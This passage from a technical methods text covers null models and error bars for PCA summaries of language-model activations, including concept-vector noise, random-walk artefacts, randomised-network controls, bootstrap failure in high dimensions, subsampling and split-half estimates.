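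But the noise in a concept vector comes from the prompts behind it, and activations vary far more in some directions than in others. The number that matters is D, the effective number of dimensions that the noise fills. For k centred vectors, the share at the bulk edge is roughly

(1/√(k − 1) + 1/√D)².

When D is 15, the Tracy–Widom approximation gives seven noise vectors a first eigenvalue that accounts for 35% of the total variance on average. The 95th percentile of the first eigenvalue is about 48% of the average total variance, but the 95th percentile of its share is about 45%, because samples with a large first eigenvalue also tend to have a large total. The participation ratio (PR) is about 4.2 instead of 6. When D is 40, the first eigenvalue's average share is still 28%.

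Channels this narrow occur in language models. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the PR of the residual stream at the "decision token", a control token at the end of the prompt. The PR was 14.7 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, 8.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. For GPT-OSS-20B it was 9.4, or 12.8 after standardising each unit. In the three models where the comparison was possible, the PR was 2.6 to 9.4 times higher at the tokens of the request.

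After column permutation, the PR at the decision token was 12 to 25 times higher than in the real data. This makes column permutation a poor null for concept vectors. Shuffling each unit separately makes the units independent, and the noise then spreads over many more dimensions than the model's real noise can occupy. A better test shuffles the prompts among the concepts:

1. Subtract from each prompt's activation vector the mean for its own concept, which leaves the variation within concepts.
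2. Reassign these residuals to the concepts at random, keeping the number of prompts per concept.
3. Average the residuals for each concept, centre the resulting vectors, and record their first share and total variance.
4. Repeat many times, and compare both numbers with the real ones.

Comparing the total variance of the real concept vectors with that of the shuffled ones shows whether estimation noise matters. If the real vectors have a hundred times the variance, noise contributes only about 1% of it. The noise depends heavily on how many observations each vector averages. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) averages each token's activations over its occurrences in Wikipedia articles. The noise is 40% of the typical distance between two tokens' positions for a token that occurs five times, 21% for ten to a hundred occurrences, and 2% above a thousand. Variance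 scales with the square of distance, so the corresponding variance ratios are about 16%, 4% and 0.04%.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) tested 1,036 concept vectors by estimating each one twice from independent data in three models. For every concept, the distance to its nearest neighbour was at least 2.4 times the noise in its own direction. This is good evidence that the vectors differ from each other, although for the closest pairs the noise may still amount to a sixth of the squared distance.

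Even accurately estimated concept vectors can appear to share an axis if they lie in a low-dimensional subspace. If seven unrelated concepts lay at random positions in a 15-dimensional subspace, their first component would also explain 35% of the variance on average, even with unlimited prompts. The null model for an axis shared by particular concepts is therefore a set of other concepts measured at the same layer and token position.

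### One unit with most of the variance

In many language models, a few units of the residual stream take values far larger than the others. Researchers call these values massive activations. Reblitz-Richardson found that one unit accounted for 59% of the residual stream's variance in Qwen2.5-7B. The largest unit accounted for 32% in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.4% in OLMo-3.

If one unit accounts for 59% of the total variance, the first component of the covariance matrix must explain at least 59%. Column permutation does not reveal that a single unit causes this, because the first component of the shuffled data also explains at least 59%.

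A covariance-matched null, which draws random directions from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, can fail in the same way. Reblitz-Richardson used it to test whether a direction of interest, such as the one separating refusal from compliance, lies within a three-dimensional "moral subspace" built from differences between mean activations on moral content. The score was the fraction of a direction's length that falls inside the subspace. The next table gives the 95th percentile of the score for random directions, the 95th percentile of the cosine between two random directions, and the PR before and after standardising.

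| Model | Variance in largest unit | Null for subspace score | Null for cosine | PR, raw | PR, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 1.4% | 0.26 | 0.26 | 43 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.36 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 0.92 | 0.995 | 1.0 | 39 |

On Qwen, a real direction would need more than 92% of its length inside the subspace to stand out from random ones. The null is saturated, so close to the maximum that hardly any result could exceed it. Its covariance puts nearly all the variance along one direction, so nearly every random draw points along that direction. The PR of 1.0 is compatible with 59% in one unit only if other large units rise and fall together with it. The same distortion affects the real directions. On Qwen, the directions for "ethics" and "moral" had a raw cosine of 0.90.

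Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is to standardise each unit by dividing its values by their standard deviation in a sample with the same prompt format and token position. The sample excludes "sink" tokens, which attract much of the model's attention and have the most extreme values. Standardising raised Qwen's PR from 1.0 to 39. OLMo-3 served as a check on the method. It has no dominant unit, so standardising should not change the conclusion, and it did not.

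Standardising also shrinks directions whose high variance is meaningful. As a second check, Reblitz-Richardson removed every unit that held more than 5% of the variance. In one test, the two methods led to opposite conclusions. After standardising, the refusal direction scored 0.20 and the control directions 0.10. After removing the large units, the refusal direction scored 0.21 and the controls 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that changing the null model cannot fix such a case and recommends a different token position or prompt format.

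### A positive control that scores below noise

Another failure occurred at the decision token. Reblitz-Richardson included a positive control, a comparison that ought to succeed, which left out each moral direction in turn and scored it by projecting it onto the subspace built from the others. On OLMo-3 the moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions. No outlier explains this result, since the largest unit at this position held only 0.2% of the variance and standardising lowered the 95th percentile only to 0.52.

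The low effective dimension of the activations explains the result. A random direction in D dimensions has about √(3/D) of its length in a fixed three-dimensional subspace. That fraction is 0.03 for D = 4,096, but 0.45 for the measured participation ratio of 14.7, which matches the score of the moral directions. A low score for refusal at this position therefore could not show that refusal lies outside the moral subspace, because the moral directions themselves scored no higher than random directions would.

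The test can still work when PR is low. On GPT-OSS, the positive control scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48, although the decision token's PR was only 8% of its value after column permutation. The positive control is a more direct check than PR, and it takes little compute.

Reblitz-Richardson argues that cosines between two decision directions remain usable at this position. He reports a cosine of about 0.10 between refusal and moral judgment on OLMo-3, against a null of 0.41. This result supports saying that the test found no alignment. It is weaker evidence that the model actively separates the two directions, because two random directions in 15 dimensions have a cosine below 0.10 in absolute value about 30% of the time.

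### A noisy reference shared by every vector

Many concept vectors are computed by subtracting a common reference, such as the mean activation on neutral prompts. If the reference is noisy, every vector contains the same error. Suppose k estimated means x₁, …, xₖ and the estimated reference b are all pure noise with the same variance in a high-dimensional space. The concept vectors are dᵢ = xᵢ − b.

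The inner product of two different concept vectors is

dᵢ·dⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ − xᵢ·b − xⱼ·b + b·b.

Independent noise vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the first three terms are close to zero and the inner product is about |b|². The squared length of each concept vector is about |xᵢ|² + |b|², or 2|b|². The expected cosine is therefore about 0.5, even though the vectors contain no concepts.

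A k by k table of cosines with ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere has a first eigenvalue of 1 + (k − 1)/2. Without centring, the first component's share is

(k + 1)/(2k),

which is 57% for seven vectors and approaches 50% as k grows. All the vectors load on this component equally, so it looks like a shared factor.

Centring removes the error, because subtracting the mean of the dᵢ cancels b and leaves xᵢ minus the mean of the x's. Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors avoid the problem because each is a difference from the mean over all emotions. After centring, k noise vectors have an average cosine of −1/(k − 1), or −0.17 when k = 7, so small negative cosines are not evidence of a contrast between concepts.

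Centring also removes any real shift that all the concepts share. This is a problem when a researcher wants to show that such a shift exists, for example that every emotion moves the model away from neutral in the same direction. In that case, a larger reference sample helps. If the reference averages r times as many prompts as each concept, the expected cosine falls to 1/(1 + r), which is 0.2 for r = 4. Using separate neutral prompts for each concept reduces it to zero.

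Text that all the prompts share has the same effect as a noisy reference, and collecting more prompts doesn't reduce that effect. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averaged activations over requests that called for the same tool, such as a weather lookup or a calendar. The average cosine between 200 of these tool vectors ranged from 0.79 to 0.96 in four instruction-tuned models. Averages for 200 topics unrelated to tools, collected with the same long list of tools in the prompt, had cosines of 0.945 to 0.963. The high cosines between tool vectors therefore come mostly from the shared prompt text.

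*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) uses a template-controlled comparison to keep such formatting effects out of its estimates, then counts the dimensions of the shift above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.05, the count levelled off well below the number of prompts as the sample grew from 50 to 200, so sample size was not limiting the count. With a cutoff of 0.20, the only dimension left for Llama and Gemma was the mean shift.

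### Points that follow one another

Some researchers apply PCA to a sequence, such as one prompt's activations across layers or a network's weights across training steps. Each point starts from the previous one, and this alone produces a dominant first component. The natural null model is a random walk, in which each step goes in a new random direction. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proves that the first component explains about 61% of the variance of a long random walk in many dimensions.

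*High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (Moore and Ahmed, 2017) gives a derivation that needs little more than the Pythagorean theorem. The derivation starts with m points separated by steps of length one, in so many dimensions that the steps are nearly orthogonal.

1. The squared distance between points i and j is |i − j|, the number of steps between them.
2. The total squared distance from the mean is the sum over all pairs of points, divided by m. For the walk, this comes to (m² − 1)/6.
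3. Leaving aside the dimension that centring removes, the inverse of the centred Gram matrix has 2 on its diagonal (1 at the two ends) and −1 next to the diagonal. Multiplying a sequence by this matrix measures how sharply the sequence bends at each point.
4. A cosine wave that makes s half-cycles over the walk keeps its shape under this operation and shrinks by a factor of 2 − 2cos(πs/m), or about π²s²/m². It is therefore an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue in the Gram matrix is about m²/(π²s²).
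5. Dividing by the total, about m²/6, gives component s a share of 6/(π²s²).

The first three components explain 61%, 15% and 7% of the walk's variance, and 12 components explain 95%. The PR is exactly 2.5 in the limit, even though every step goes in a new dimension. The first component explains more of the variance in shorter walks, 65% for five points and 75% for three. In Moore and Ahmed's simulations, it explained about the same average share in low-dimensional walks as in high-dimensional ones, but the share varied more from walk to walk in low dimensions.

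The cosine waves also determine what the plots look like. The first component makes half a cycle, so it moves steadily from one end to the other. The second makes a full cycle, so it moves out and comes back. Plotted against each other, they form a parabola with a turning point halfway along. Other pairs of components form more elaborate loops, known as Lissajous curves. A random walk has no phases, but it still produces the parabola, which can be misread as a process with two phases. Geneticists have found the same waves in maps of populations, and *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses how the simplest reading of a PCA plot can be wrong in neuroscience.

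Column permutation is useless as a test here because it destroys the order of the activations as well as the correlations between columns, so almost any slowly changing sequence will pass. The first component's share of the variance has to be compared with 61%, the share expected for a long random walk in many dimensions, or with simulated walks that have the same number of steps and the same step lengths.

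#### Training steps

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared two real training runs with their theory. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, they recorded the weights at 1,500 consecutive steps early, midway and late in training. The spectrum matched that of a random walk except that the first component was larger, especially late in training. Constant drift would produce this difference, because it adds variance along one direction and doesn't change the other components. The amount by which the first component exceeds 61%, the share expected from a random walk without drift, is therefore the evidence that training moved the weights in a consistent direction.

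A simpler linear classifier behaved more like a random walk with a pull towards a fixed point. If the pull removes a fraction α of the distance at each step, the walk looks like an ordinary random walk for about 1/[α(2 − α)] steps, and then its spectrum flattens. With α = 0.01, the flattening starts after about 50 steps. Activations at consecutive tokens of a text probably resemble this case more than a free walk, since they stay within a limited range. A suitable null model shifts each column along the text by a different random number of tokens, wrapping the end round to the beginning. This keeps each column smooth but removes the alignment between columns.

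Turning points can still be real. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies PCA to the outputs of small transformers at successive training checkpoints and warns that turning points may be artefacts of this kind. It interprets the trend in its own plots only because the loss on unfamiliar data, which does not depend on PCA, shows the same trend.

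Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, studied a different optimisation path. They adjusted a single input vector until a frozen language model could reproduce a text from it, then repeatedly extended the text by one token, starting from the previous solution each time. Across model families, 30 to 100 components explained 99% of the variance of these paths, in spaces of 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions. A long random walk with equal steps also needs only about 60. The average path needed 83 for Llama-3.1-8B, 50 for Pythia-1.4B, 33 for SmolLM2-1.7B and 31 for Gemma 3 4B, so the Llama paths were less concentrated than such a walk and the others were more concentrated. A firmer comparison would simulate walks with each path's own step lengths, since a few long steps can concentrate the variance by themselves. Tarasov and colleagues limit their claim of low dimensionality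 to individual paths, because equally good solutions from different runs were nearly orthogonal.

#### Layers

The residual stream resembles a random walk across layers because each layer adds its output to it. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) compressed residual-stream vectors to two dimensions with a small neural network and found curving trajectories that straightened in later layers. The formula for PCA does not apply directly to a nonlinear method, but accumulated steps would be expected to produce smooth curves. Attributing the curves to the model's computation would require checking whether simulated random walks produce similar ones under the same compression.

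A plain random walk is too simple a null model for the steps between layers, because the steps usually differ in length and all prompts may share part of each one. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* uses richer null models for the 13 hidden states of Pythia-160M. One gives each transition between layers its own average step and adds independent noise to every coordinate. Another keeps the average steps but uses noise with the full measured covariance.

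The same work shows that pooling layers can mislead. Sixteen components fitted to all 13 hidden states together retained 83% of the pooled variance, but 79% of the variance in the middle of the network, 52% at the output and only 12% at the input. Layers with large activations dominate a pooled PCA, so its total is a poor measure of the variance retained in the other layers.

#### Separating order from dimension

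Applying PCA to a sequence's steps instead of its positions is the simpler of two methods that can reveal how many dimensions the sequence uses. The steps of a random walk are independent, so the ordinary null models apply to them.

Moore and Ahmed use the other method, out-of-sample PCA. They find the components from the first half of a sequence and measure the variance along those directions in short stretches of the second half. Directions that only reflect the path taken in the first half no longer show more variance than the others. In a simulated walk with equal variance in all 100 dimensions, the measured variances were nearly equal. In another walk, where 14 of the 100 dimensions had a hundred times the variance of the rest, the method identified those 14.

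Moore and Ahmed developed these ideas to study influenza. Earlier researchers had mapped the evolution of H3N2 in two dimensions and found that extra dimensions did not improve the fit. Moore and Ahmed simulated a random walk in 100 dimensions, and two dimensions fitted it just as well, so the earlier result does not show that the virus evolves in a low-dimensional space. In the real data, the squared distance between strains grew in proportion to the years between them, as it does in a high-dimensional walk. Moore and Ahmed concluded that a walk with fewer than ten dimensions was unlikely to have produced this pattern.

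### Structure that comes from the text or the prompt

A component can pass all these tests and still have nothing to do with what the model learned. Text has structure before it enters a network, since some words are common and some occur together, and every occurrence of a token starts from the same input vector. A network with random weights preserves much of this structure in its activations. To attribute a spectrum to training, a researcher should run the same prompts through a randomised copy of the network, compute the same summary, and compare the two.

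Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few features in a large dictionary. To score a feature, a language model first explains in writing when the feature is active, and a language model then uses that explanation to judge whether marked tokens activate it. A high score means the explanation predicts the feature's behaviour.

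They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained networks, the same networks before training, and networks whose weights they redrew at random while keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. They made versions of the redrawn networks with and without the trained input vectors. As a further control, they fed a trained network fresh random noise in place of each token's input vector.

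For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise-input control was close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider for the smallest models. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were also broadly similar for trained and randomised networks. A high score is therefore not enough to conclude that a feature reflects something the model learned.

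Heap and colleagues found one measurement that separated trained from randomised networks, the entropy of each feature's activity over different tokens, which is low if the feature responds to only one or two tokens. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in randomised ones. The features of random networks were easy to explain because they mostly detected single tokens. Heap and colleagues did not test the share of variance in the first component, but the same doubt applies to it because token identity can also create large components. The networks with redrawn weights are a better null than the untrained ones, because the untrained networks differ from trained ones in the overall size of their weights.

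Comparison with a random network tests whether training matters, but not whether the structure is specific to the concepts in question. Testing that requires a control with unrelated concepts in the same prompt. Wu and colleagues compared their tool vectors with both random points and matched prompts, and the results looked very different depending on which null they used.

With 15 tools, the first component explained 27.5% of the variance in Gemma 3 4B and 21.0% in Qwen 3 4B, compared with 7% if all components explained equal shares. With 200 tools, 36 components explained 90% of the variance in Gemma 3 4B, compared with 167 components for 200 random points. The model therefore appears to represent the tools in a low-dimensional space.

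The matched control kept the list of 200 tools in the prompt and replaced the requests with 200 topics unrelated to tools.

| Model | Components for 90%, tools | Components for 90%, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 36 | 39 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 80 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84 | 11 |

The tools were clearly more concentrated than other topics in only one of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B. In a smaller version with 15 tools and 15 topics such as Roman history and music theory, the tools needed 10 or 11 components and the topics 7 to 9, so the tools were less concentrated in every model. Most of the gap between tools and random points therefore comes from general properties of activations under this prompt.

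The count also changed with details that have little to do with tools. In Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 57 to 27 when the list grew from 500 to 750 tools, probably because the prompt was very long. Choosing 500 tools with more varied names reduced it from 57 to 30. Wu and colleagues treat the spectrum only as a description. Their evidence that the tool vectors matter is that adding the difference between two of them to the model's activations switched the call to the intended tool in 56 to 78% of pairs in their main test.

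### Matching the null to the claim

Each null model in the table keeps the features of the data that could produce a large component on their own. Many studies make more than one of these claims and need a separate comparison for each.

| Claim | Null that tests it | What the null keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Several probes share a factor across prompts | Shuffle whole templates separately for each probe | Resemblance between paraphrases |
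| Concept vectors differ by more than estimation noise | Shuffle within-concept residuals among the concepts | The covariance of the activations and the prompts per concept |
| These concepts share an axis that others do not | Other concepts at the same layer and token position | The narrowness of the channel |
| A main axis involves many units | Recompute after standardising, and again without the largest units | The correlations between the remaining units |
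| A direction lies outside a subspace | Random directions with matched covariance, plus a positive control | The effective dimension at that position |
| All concepts shift the same way from neutral | Noise vectors minus one noisy reference | The error that the vectors share |
| A path across layers or training steps is low-dimensional or has phases | Random walks with the same number and lengths of steps | The dependence of each point on the one before |
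| Activations along a text share a pattern | Shift each column by a different number of tokens | The smoothness of each column |
| Training created the structure | The same prompts in a network with redrawn weights | The structure of the text and the architecture |
| The structure is specific to a set of concepts | Unrelated requests inside the same prompt | The effect of the shared prompt |

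## Error bars: bootstrap, subsampling and split halves

Unlike a null model, an error bar shows how much a reported value would change if the researcher had run other prompts. Researchers usually compute one with the bootstrap, which treats the sample as if it were the population and draws new samples from it. For explained-variance shares, the bootstrap works well in some tables and fails badly in others.

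### Where the bootstrap works

The standard textbook example is a table of 88 students' exam marks in mechanics, vectors, algebra, analysis and statistics, described in R Documentation's *Open/Closed Book Examination Data*. Bradley Efron and Robert Tibshirani used it in *An Introduction to the Bootstrap* (1993) to put an error bar on the first principal component's share of the variance.

1. Draw 88 students at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
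2. Compute the covariance matrix of their marks and the first component's share.
3. Repeat many times, say 1,000.
4. Report the standard deviation of these shares as the standard error. For a 95% "percentile interval", report their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The first component explains about 62% of the variance, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Conditions are favourable here because there are many more students than subjects (gamma is 0.06) and no other eigenvalue comes close to the first, as the other four components together explain only 38% of the variance. If the five subjects were unrelated and had equal variances, the bulk edge would be at 31%.

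### Equal eigenvalues

El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions*, summarise earlier results, including work by Beran and Srivastava from 1985, for the case where the number of variables stays fixed while the sample grows. The bootstrap distribution of the eigenvalues then converges to the right one if all the true eigenvalues are different, but not if some are equal. The bootstrap is therefore least reliable on pure noise, whose true eigenvalues are all equal.

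Two unrelated variables are enough to see why. The first component's share is (1 + |r|)/2, where r is the sample correlation. In a large sample r is about Z/√n, where Z is a standard normal number. Resampling adds a second error of the same size, Z*/√n. The real error in the share and the bootstrap's imitation of it are then

|Z|/(2√n) and (|Z + Z*| − |Z|)/(2√n).

Both shrink at the same rate, so more data doesn't reduce the difference between them relative to their size, and the second depends on Z, whose value varies from sample to sample. With 100 observations, the estimated share averages 54% when the true share is 50%, a bias of 4 points. The resampled shares average a little under 56%, so the bootstrap estimates the bias at less than 2 points.

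### Many variables

A more common problem in interpretability is that p is not small compared with n. El Karoui and Purdom simulated 1,000 observations of 10 to 500 normally distributed variables. Every true eigenvalue was 1 except the first, which they varied. They generated 1,000 data sets for each setting and resampled each one 999 times. The last column of the table gives the percentage of 95% percentile intervals that contained the true first eigenvalue.

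| Variables | True first eigenvalue | Real bias | Bootstrap estimate of bias | Bootstrap variance ÷ real variance | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 (noise) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 1.7 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 71% |
| 100 | 1 (noise) | 0.70 | 0.42 | 4.4 | 0% |
| 500 | 1 (noise) | 1.88 | 1.70 | 60 | 0% |
| 500 | 3.1 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 2.2 | 0% |
| 500 | 8.8 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 16% |
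| 500 | 36 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.0 | 90% |

The bootstrap underestimates the bias for noise and overestimates it for a moderate spike, so no fixed adjustment would correct it. With 500 variables, a true eigenvalue of 3.1 is well above the detection threshold of 1.7, yet the percentile interval practically never contains it. The sample eigenvalue averages about 3.8, and resampling typically adds another 1.0, which moves the interval further from the true value. An interval built from the sample eigenvalue and the bootstrap standard error contains the true value 73% of the time, largely because that standard error is too big.

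When the true first eigenvalue is 36, the percentile interval is nearly right, even though the first component explains only 7% of the true variance. The interval's accuracy depends on how far the eigenvalue is from the others, not on its share of the variance. El Karoui and Purdom likewise prove that the bootstrap works for a few large, distinct eigenvalues that are far enough above the rest, even if together they explain a vanishing fraction of the total variance.

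Claims about a dominant axis often rest on the gap between the first two eigenvalues, and the bootstrap is similarly unreliable for this gap. With 500 variables and a true first eigenvalue of 3.1, the sample gap was too small by 1.15 on average, but the bootstrap estimated a shortfall of only 0.61.

Rows of unequal length make these estimates less reliable. When El Karoui and Purdom multiplied each row by a random number from an exponential distribution, the largest eigenvalue of noise in 500 variables was too high by 14.9 instead of 1.9, and the bootstrap distribution changed greatly from one data set to the next. Activations with a few extreme tokens probably behave more like these data than like normal noise.

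Unequal rows also explain the failure on normal data. The bootstrap draws rows with replacement, which weights each row by the number of times it is drawn. These weights average 1 and have a variance of about 1, so the reweighted rows differ in length even if the original rows had similar lengths. In high dimensions, this gives reweighted noise a different spectrum from fresh noise.

### Why every interval excludes an even split

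With ten probes, the first share can't fall below 10%, the value for an even split, in any bootstrap resample, and it equals 10% only if all 45 sample correlations are exactly zero. So if a researcher reports a first share of 20% and a bootstrap interval whose lower end is well above 10%, the interval doesn't show that the probes are related, because unrelated probes would also give an interval above 10%. El Karoui and Purdom's first row covers this unrelated case with 1,000 observations, and essentially none of the intervals reached the true eigenvalue of 1.

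Comparing the bootstrap interval with the 95th percentile for noise, about 22% for 50 prompts, doesn't work either, because resampling adds a second round of sampling error. For noise, the share averages 19% in the original sample but roughly 23% in the resamples. A valid test compares the share in the original sample with the shares in permuted or simulated noise of the same shape. A bootstrap interval for the participation ratio (PR) has the same problem in the opposite direction, because the PR of ten probes can't exceed 10 in any sample.

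### Duplicated prompts

A bootstrap resample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, because each prompt has about a 37% chance of never being drawn. With 200 prompts, a resample has about 126 distinct ones, so the rank of the centred table is at most about 125 instead of 199.

The effect on the PR is larger than the 63% suggests. With n prompts, the bias law for the PR has a term 1/n that comes from comparing each prompt with itself. In a resample, any two draws are the same prompt with probability 1/n, which adds the same amount again:

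1/PR(resampled) ≈ 2/n + 1/PR(true).

Resampling affects the PR much like halving the number of prompts. If the true PR is 100 and there are 48 prompts, the measured PR is about 32 and the PRs of the resamples average about 19, so the percentile interval would surround 19.

Reblitz-Richardson rejects the row bootstrap for this reason and uses subsampling for the PR at the decision token. For OLMo-3, the estimate from 240 texts was 14.7, with an interval from 14.3 to 16.2. By the formula above, bootstrap resamples would have averaged about 13.9, which is below that interval.

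The same thing happens to counts of components. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* takes the difference between an aligned model's activations and its base model's on 200 prompts and, without centring, counts the components needed to explain 95% of the variance. It then resamples the prompts 200 times.

| Model and layer | Count from all 200 prompts | Bootstrap average | Bootstrap 95% range |
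|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | 17 | 14.5 | 13–16 |
| Gemma, layer 21 | 24 | 19.4 | 18–21 |
| Qwen, layer 13 | 5 | 5.0 | 5–6 |
| Qwen, layer 18 | 19 | 15.7 | 15–17 |
| Qwen, layer 24 | 49 | 35.9 | 34–38 |

In eight of the nine layers the paper examines, the range across resamples excludes the full-sample count. The paper attributes the shift to the 37% of prompts missing from the resamples and rightly reports the full-sample counts. But the ranges are narrow only because the resamples resemble each other, so their narrowness doesn't show that the counts are precise.

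The paper's sample-size sweep is better evidence that the counts are not far too low. With 50, 100 and 200 prompts, the count was 9, 16 and 17 for Llama and 12, 22 and 24 for Gemma. Resamples of 200 prompts gave lower counts than 100 distinct prompts did, as one would expect if resampling halves the sample. But the sweep covered only the uncentred count, in which the mean shift accounts for most of the variance. After centring, the count averages 76 to 80 across layers, much nearer to the ceiling of 199.

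### Subsampling

Subsampling avoids duplicates by drawing smaller samples without replacement.

1. Choose a subsample size m smaller than n.
2. Draw m different prompts and recompute the summary.
3. Subtract the full-sample value from the subsample value, and repeat many times.
4. Multiply these differences by √(m/(n − m)), which allows for the smaller size of the subsamples and their overlap with the full sample.
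5. Subtract the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the scaled differences from the full-sample value to get the two ends of the interval.

Half-samples are convenient because they make the factor in step 4 equal to 1. They also correct a bias proportional to 1/n, since going from n prompts to n/2 adds as much bias as the full sample has. Reblitz-Richardson's intervals extend further above the estimates than below them, as one would hope for a summary that is too low.

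When eigenvalues are equal, subsamples need to be smaller. In the example with two unrelated variables, the chance error Z enters the subsampled error multiplied by √(m/n). If the subsample size m is a small fraction of the sample size n, this term becomes small and the errors have the right distribution. But El Karoui and Purdom point out that subsamples must also be large compared with the number of variables. A researcher with ten probes and 5,000 prompts can meet both conditions by taking 500 prompts at a time. With 4,096 units and 200 prompts, no subsample size meets both. Subsampling then shows how much the summary depends on which of these prompts are used, but the interval isn't guaranteed to cover the true value.

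### Simulating from an estimated spectrum

When p is comparable to n, another option is to simulate new data instead of resampling rows. Lopes, Blandino and Aue (2017) call their version the spectral bootstrap in *Bootstrapping spectral statistics in high dimensions*.

1. Estimate the true eigenvalues from the sample eigenvalues. Lopes and colleagues use an algorithm by Ledoit and Wolf that works backwards from the generalised Marchenko–Pastur law, and they cap each estimate at twice the largest sample eigenvalue.
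2. Estimate the kurtosis of the data, a measure of how heavy the tails are.
3. Generate an n by p table of independent random numbers with mean 0, variance 1 and that kurtosis, and multiply each column by the square root of one estimated eigenvalue.
4. Compute the sample eigenvalues of this table, and from them the summary.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and use the spread of the results as the error bar.

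No row appears twice, and the simulation starts from eigenvalues corrected for sampling bias. It doesn't use the eigenvectors, so it can't give an error bar for a component's direction.

Lopes and colleagues prove that the method works for averages of a smooth function over all the eigenvalues. The PR combines two such averages, one of the eigenvalues and one of their squares, so the theory extends to it. The largest eigenvalue is not such an average, and the evidence for it comes from simulations with 500 observations and 200 to 600 variables. In one setting, ten true eigenvalues were 3 and the others were 1, and these ties make the problem hard for an ordinary bootstrap. The largest sample eigenvalue had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.13, and the method's estimates averaged 0.14 to 0.15. With a spectrum taken from real data, both figures were 0.06. With heavier tails, the estimates were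 about a third too high.

The method assumes that the rows are independent and that each is built from independent numbers with the same kurtosis. Paraphrases of one template break these assumptions, and so do a few activation vectors with very large norms. The simulations stop at gamma = 1.2, while 200 prompts and 4,096 units give gamma = 20.5.

Within those limits, the spectral bootstrap shows how much the summary would vary between samples if the true spectrum matched the estimated one. Setting every eigenvalue to 1 in step 3 turns it into a test against noise, because the simulated summaries then show what equal variances would produce. Lopes and colleagues used this version for three tests of equal variance and found false alarm rates very close to the intended rates.

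### Which units to redraw

Every method so far redraws or simulates single rows, so its error bar covers only variation across new prompts of the same kind. If the 50 prompts are ten templates with five paraphrases each, redrawing single prompts leaves nearly all ten templates in every resample, and the error bar mostly reflects the small differences between paraphrases. To test whether the result would hold for new templates, a researcher has to draw whole templates and keep their paraphrases together. Drawing ten templates with replacement gives only 6.5 different ones on average, so duplicates are a worse problem than when drawing single prompts. Leaving out one template at a time, or drawing five of the ten without replacement, avoids duplicates.

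The same applies to concepts. If a researcher draws seven times with replacement from seven concept vectors, the sample contains 4.6 distinct vectors on average, which leaves 3.6 components after centring instead of six. If the variance is split evenly, each component then has roughly 28% of it instead of 17%, so the first component's share rises whatever the concepts are. Leaving out each concept in turn is safer, and it shows whether one unusual concept creates the first component. For a longer list, such as the 171 emotions of Sofroniew and colleagues, the researcher can draw random halves.

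None of these methods shows how much the summary would vary if someone retrained the model. *Through the Looking Glass* trained eight copies of a small language model that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data. The PR of the early layers ranged from 98 to 107 in the five copies that trained successfully, and from 30 to 46 in the three that did not. Claims about what an architecture or training method produces need an error bar across training runs, but claims about one released model do not. Few groups can afford to retrain a large model to get this error bar.

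### Split halves

Split-half methods try to remove the bias instead of estimating it. The simplest version finds the first component in one half of the prompts and measures its variance in the second half. The noise that influenced the choice of direction does not recur in the second half, so it does not inflate the estimate.

For ten unrelated probes and 50 prompts, the held-out share averages 10%, which is correct, while the ordinary share averages 19%. If every pair of probes has a true correlation of 0.3, the true share is 37% and the held-out share averages about 34%, because the direction found from 25 prompts is slightly wrong. No direction has more true variance than the first true component, so the held-out variance is too low on average, while the ordinary first eigenvalue is too high. Reporting both gives a rough range for the true value.

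Concept vectors allow a stronger version. Suppose that each vector is a true vector cᵢ plus an error, and that the researcher estimates it twice, from separate prompts, to get xᵢ = cᵢ + eᵢ and yᵢ = cᵢ + fᵢ. The ordinary Gram matrix contains xᵢ·xᵢ, which averages |cᵢ|² plus the average of |eᵢ|². The product across halves has no such excess:

xᵢ·yⱼ = cᵢ·cⱼ + cᵢ·fⱼ + eᵢ·cⱼ + eᵢ·fⱼ.

If the errors are independent and average zero, the last three terms average zero for every pair, including i = j.

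1. Split each concept's prompts into two halves that share no topic or template.
2. Average each half and centre the two sets of vectors separately.
3. Compute the k by k table of products between the sets, and average it with its transpose so that it is symmetric.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of this table.

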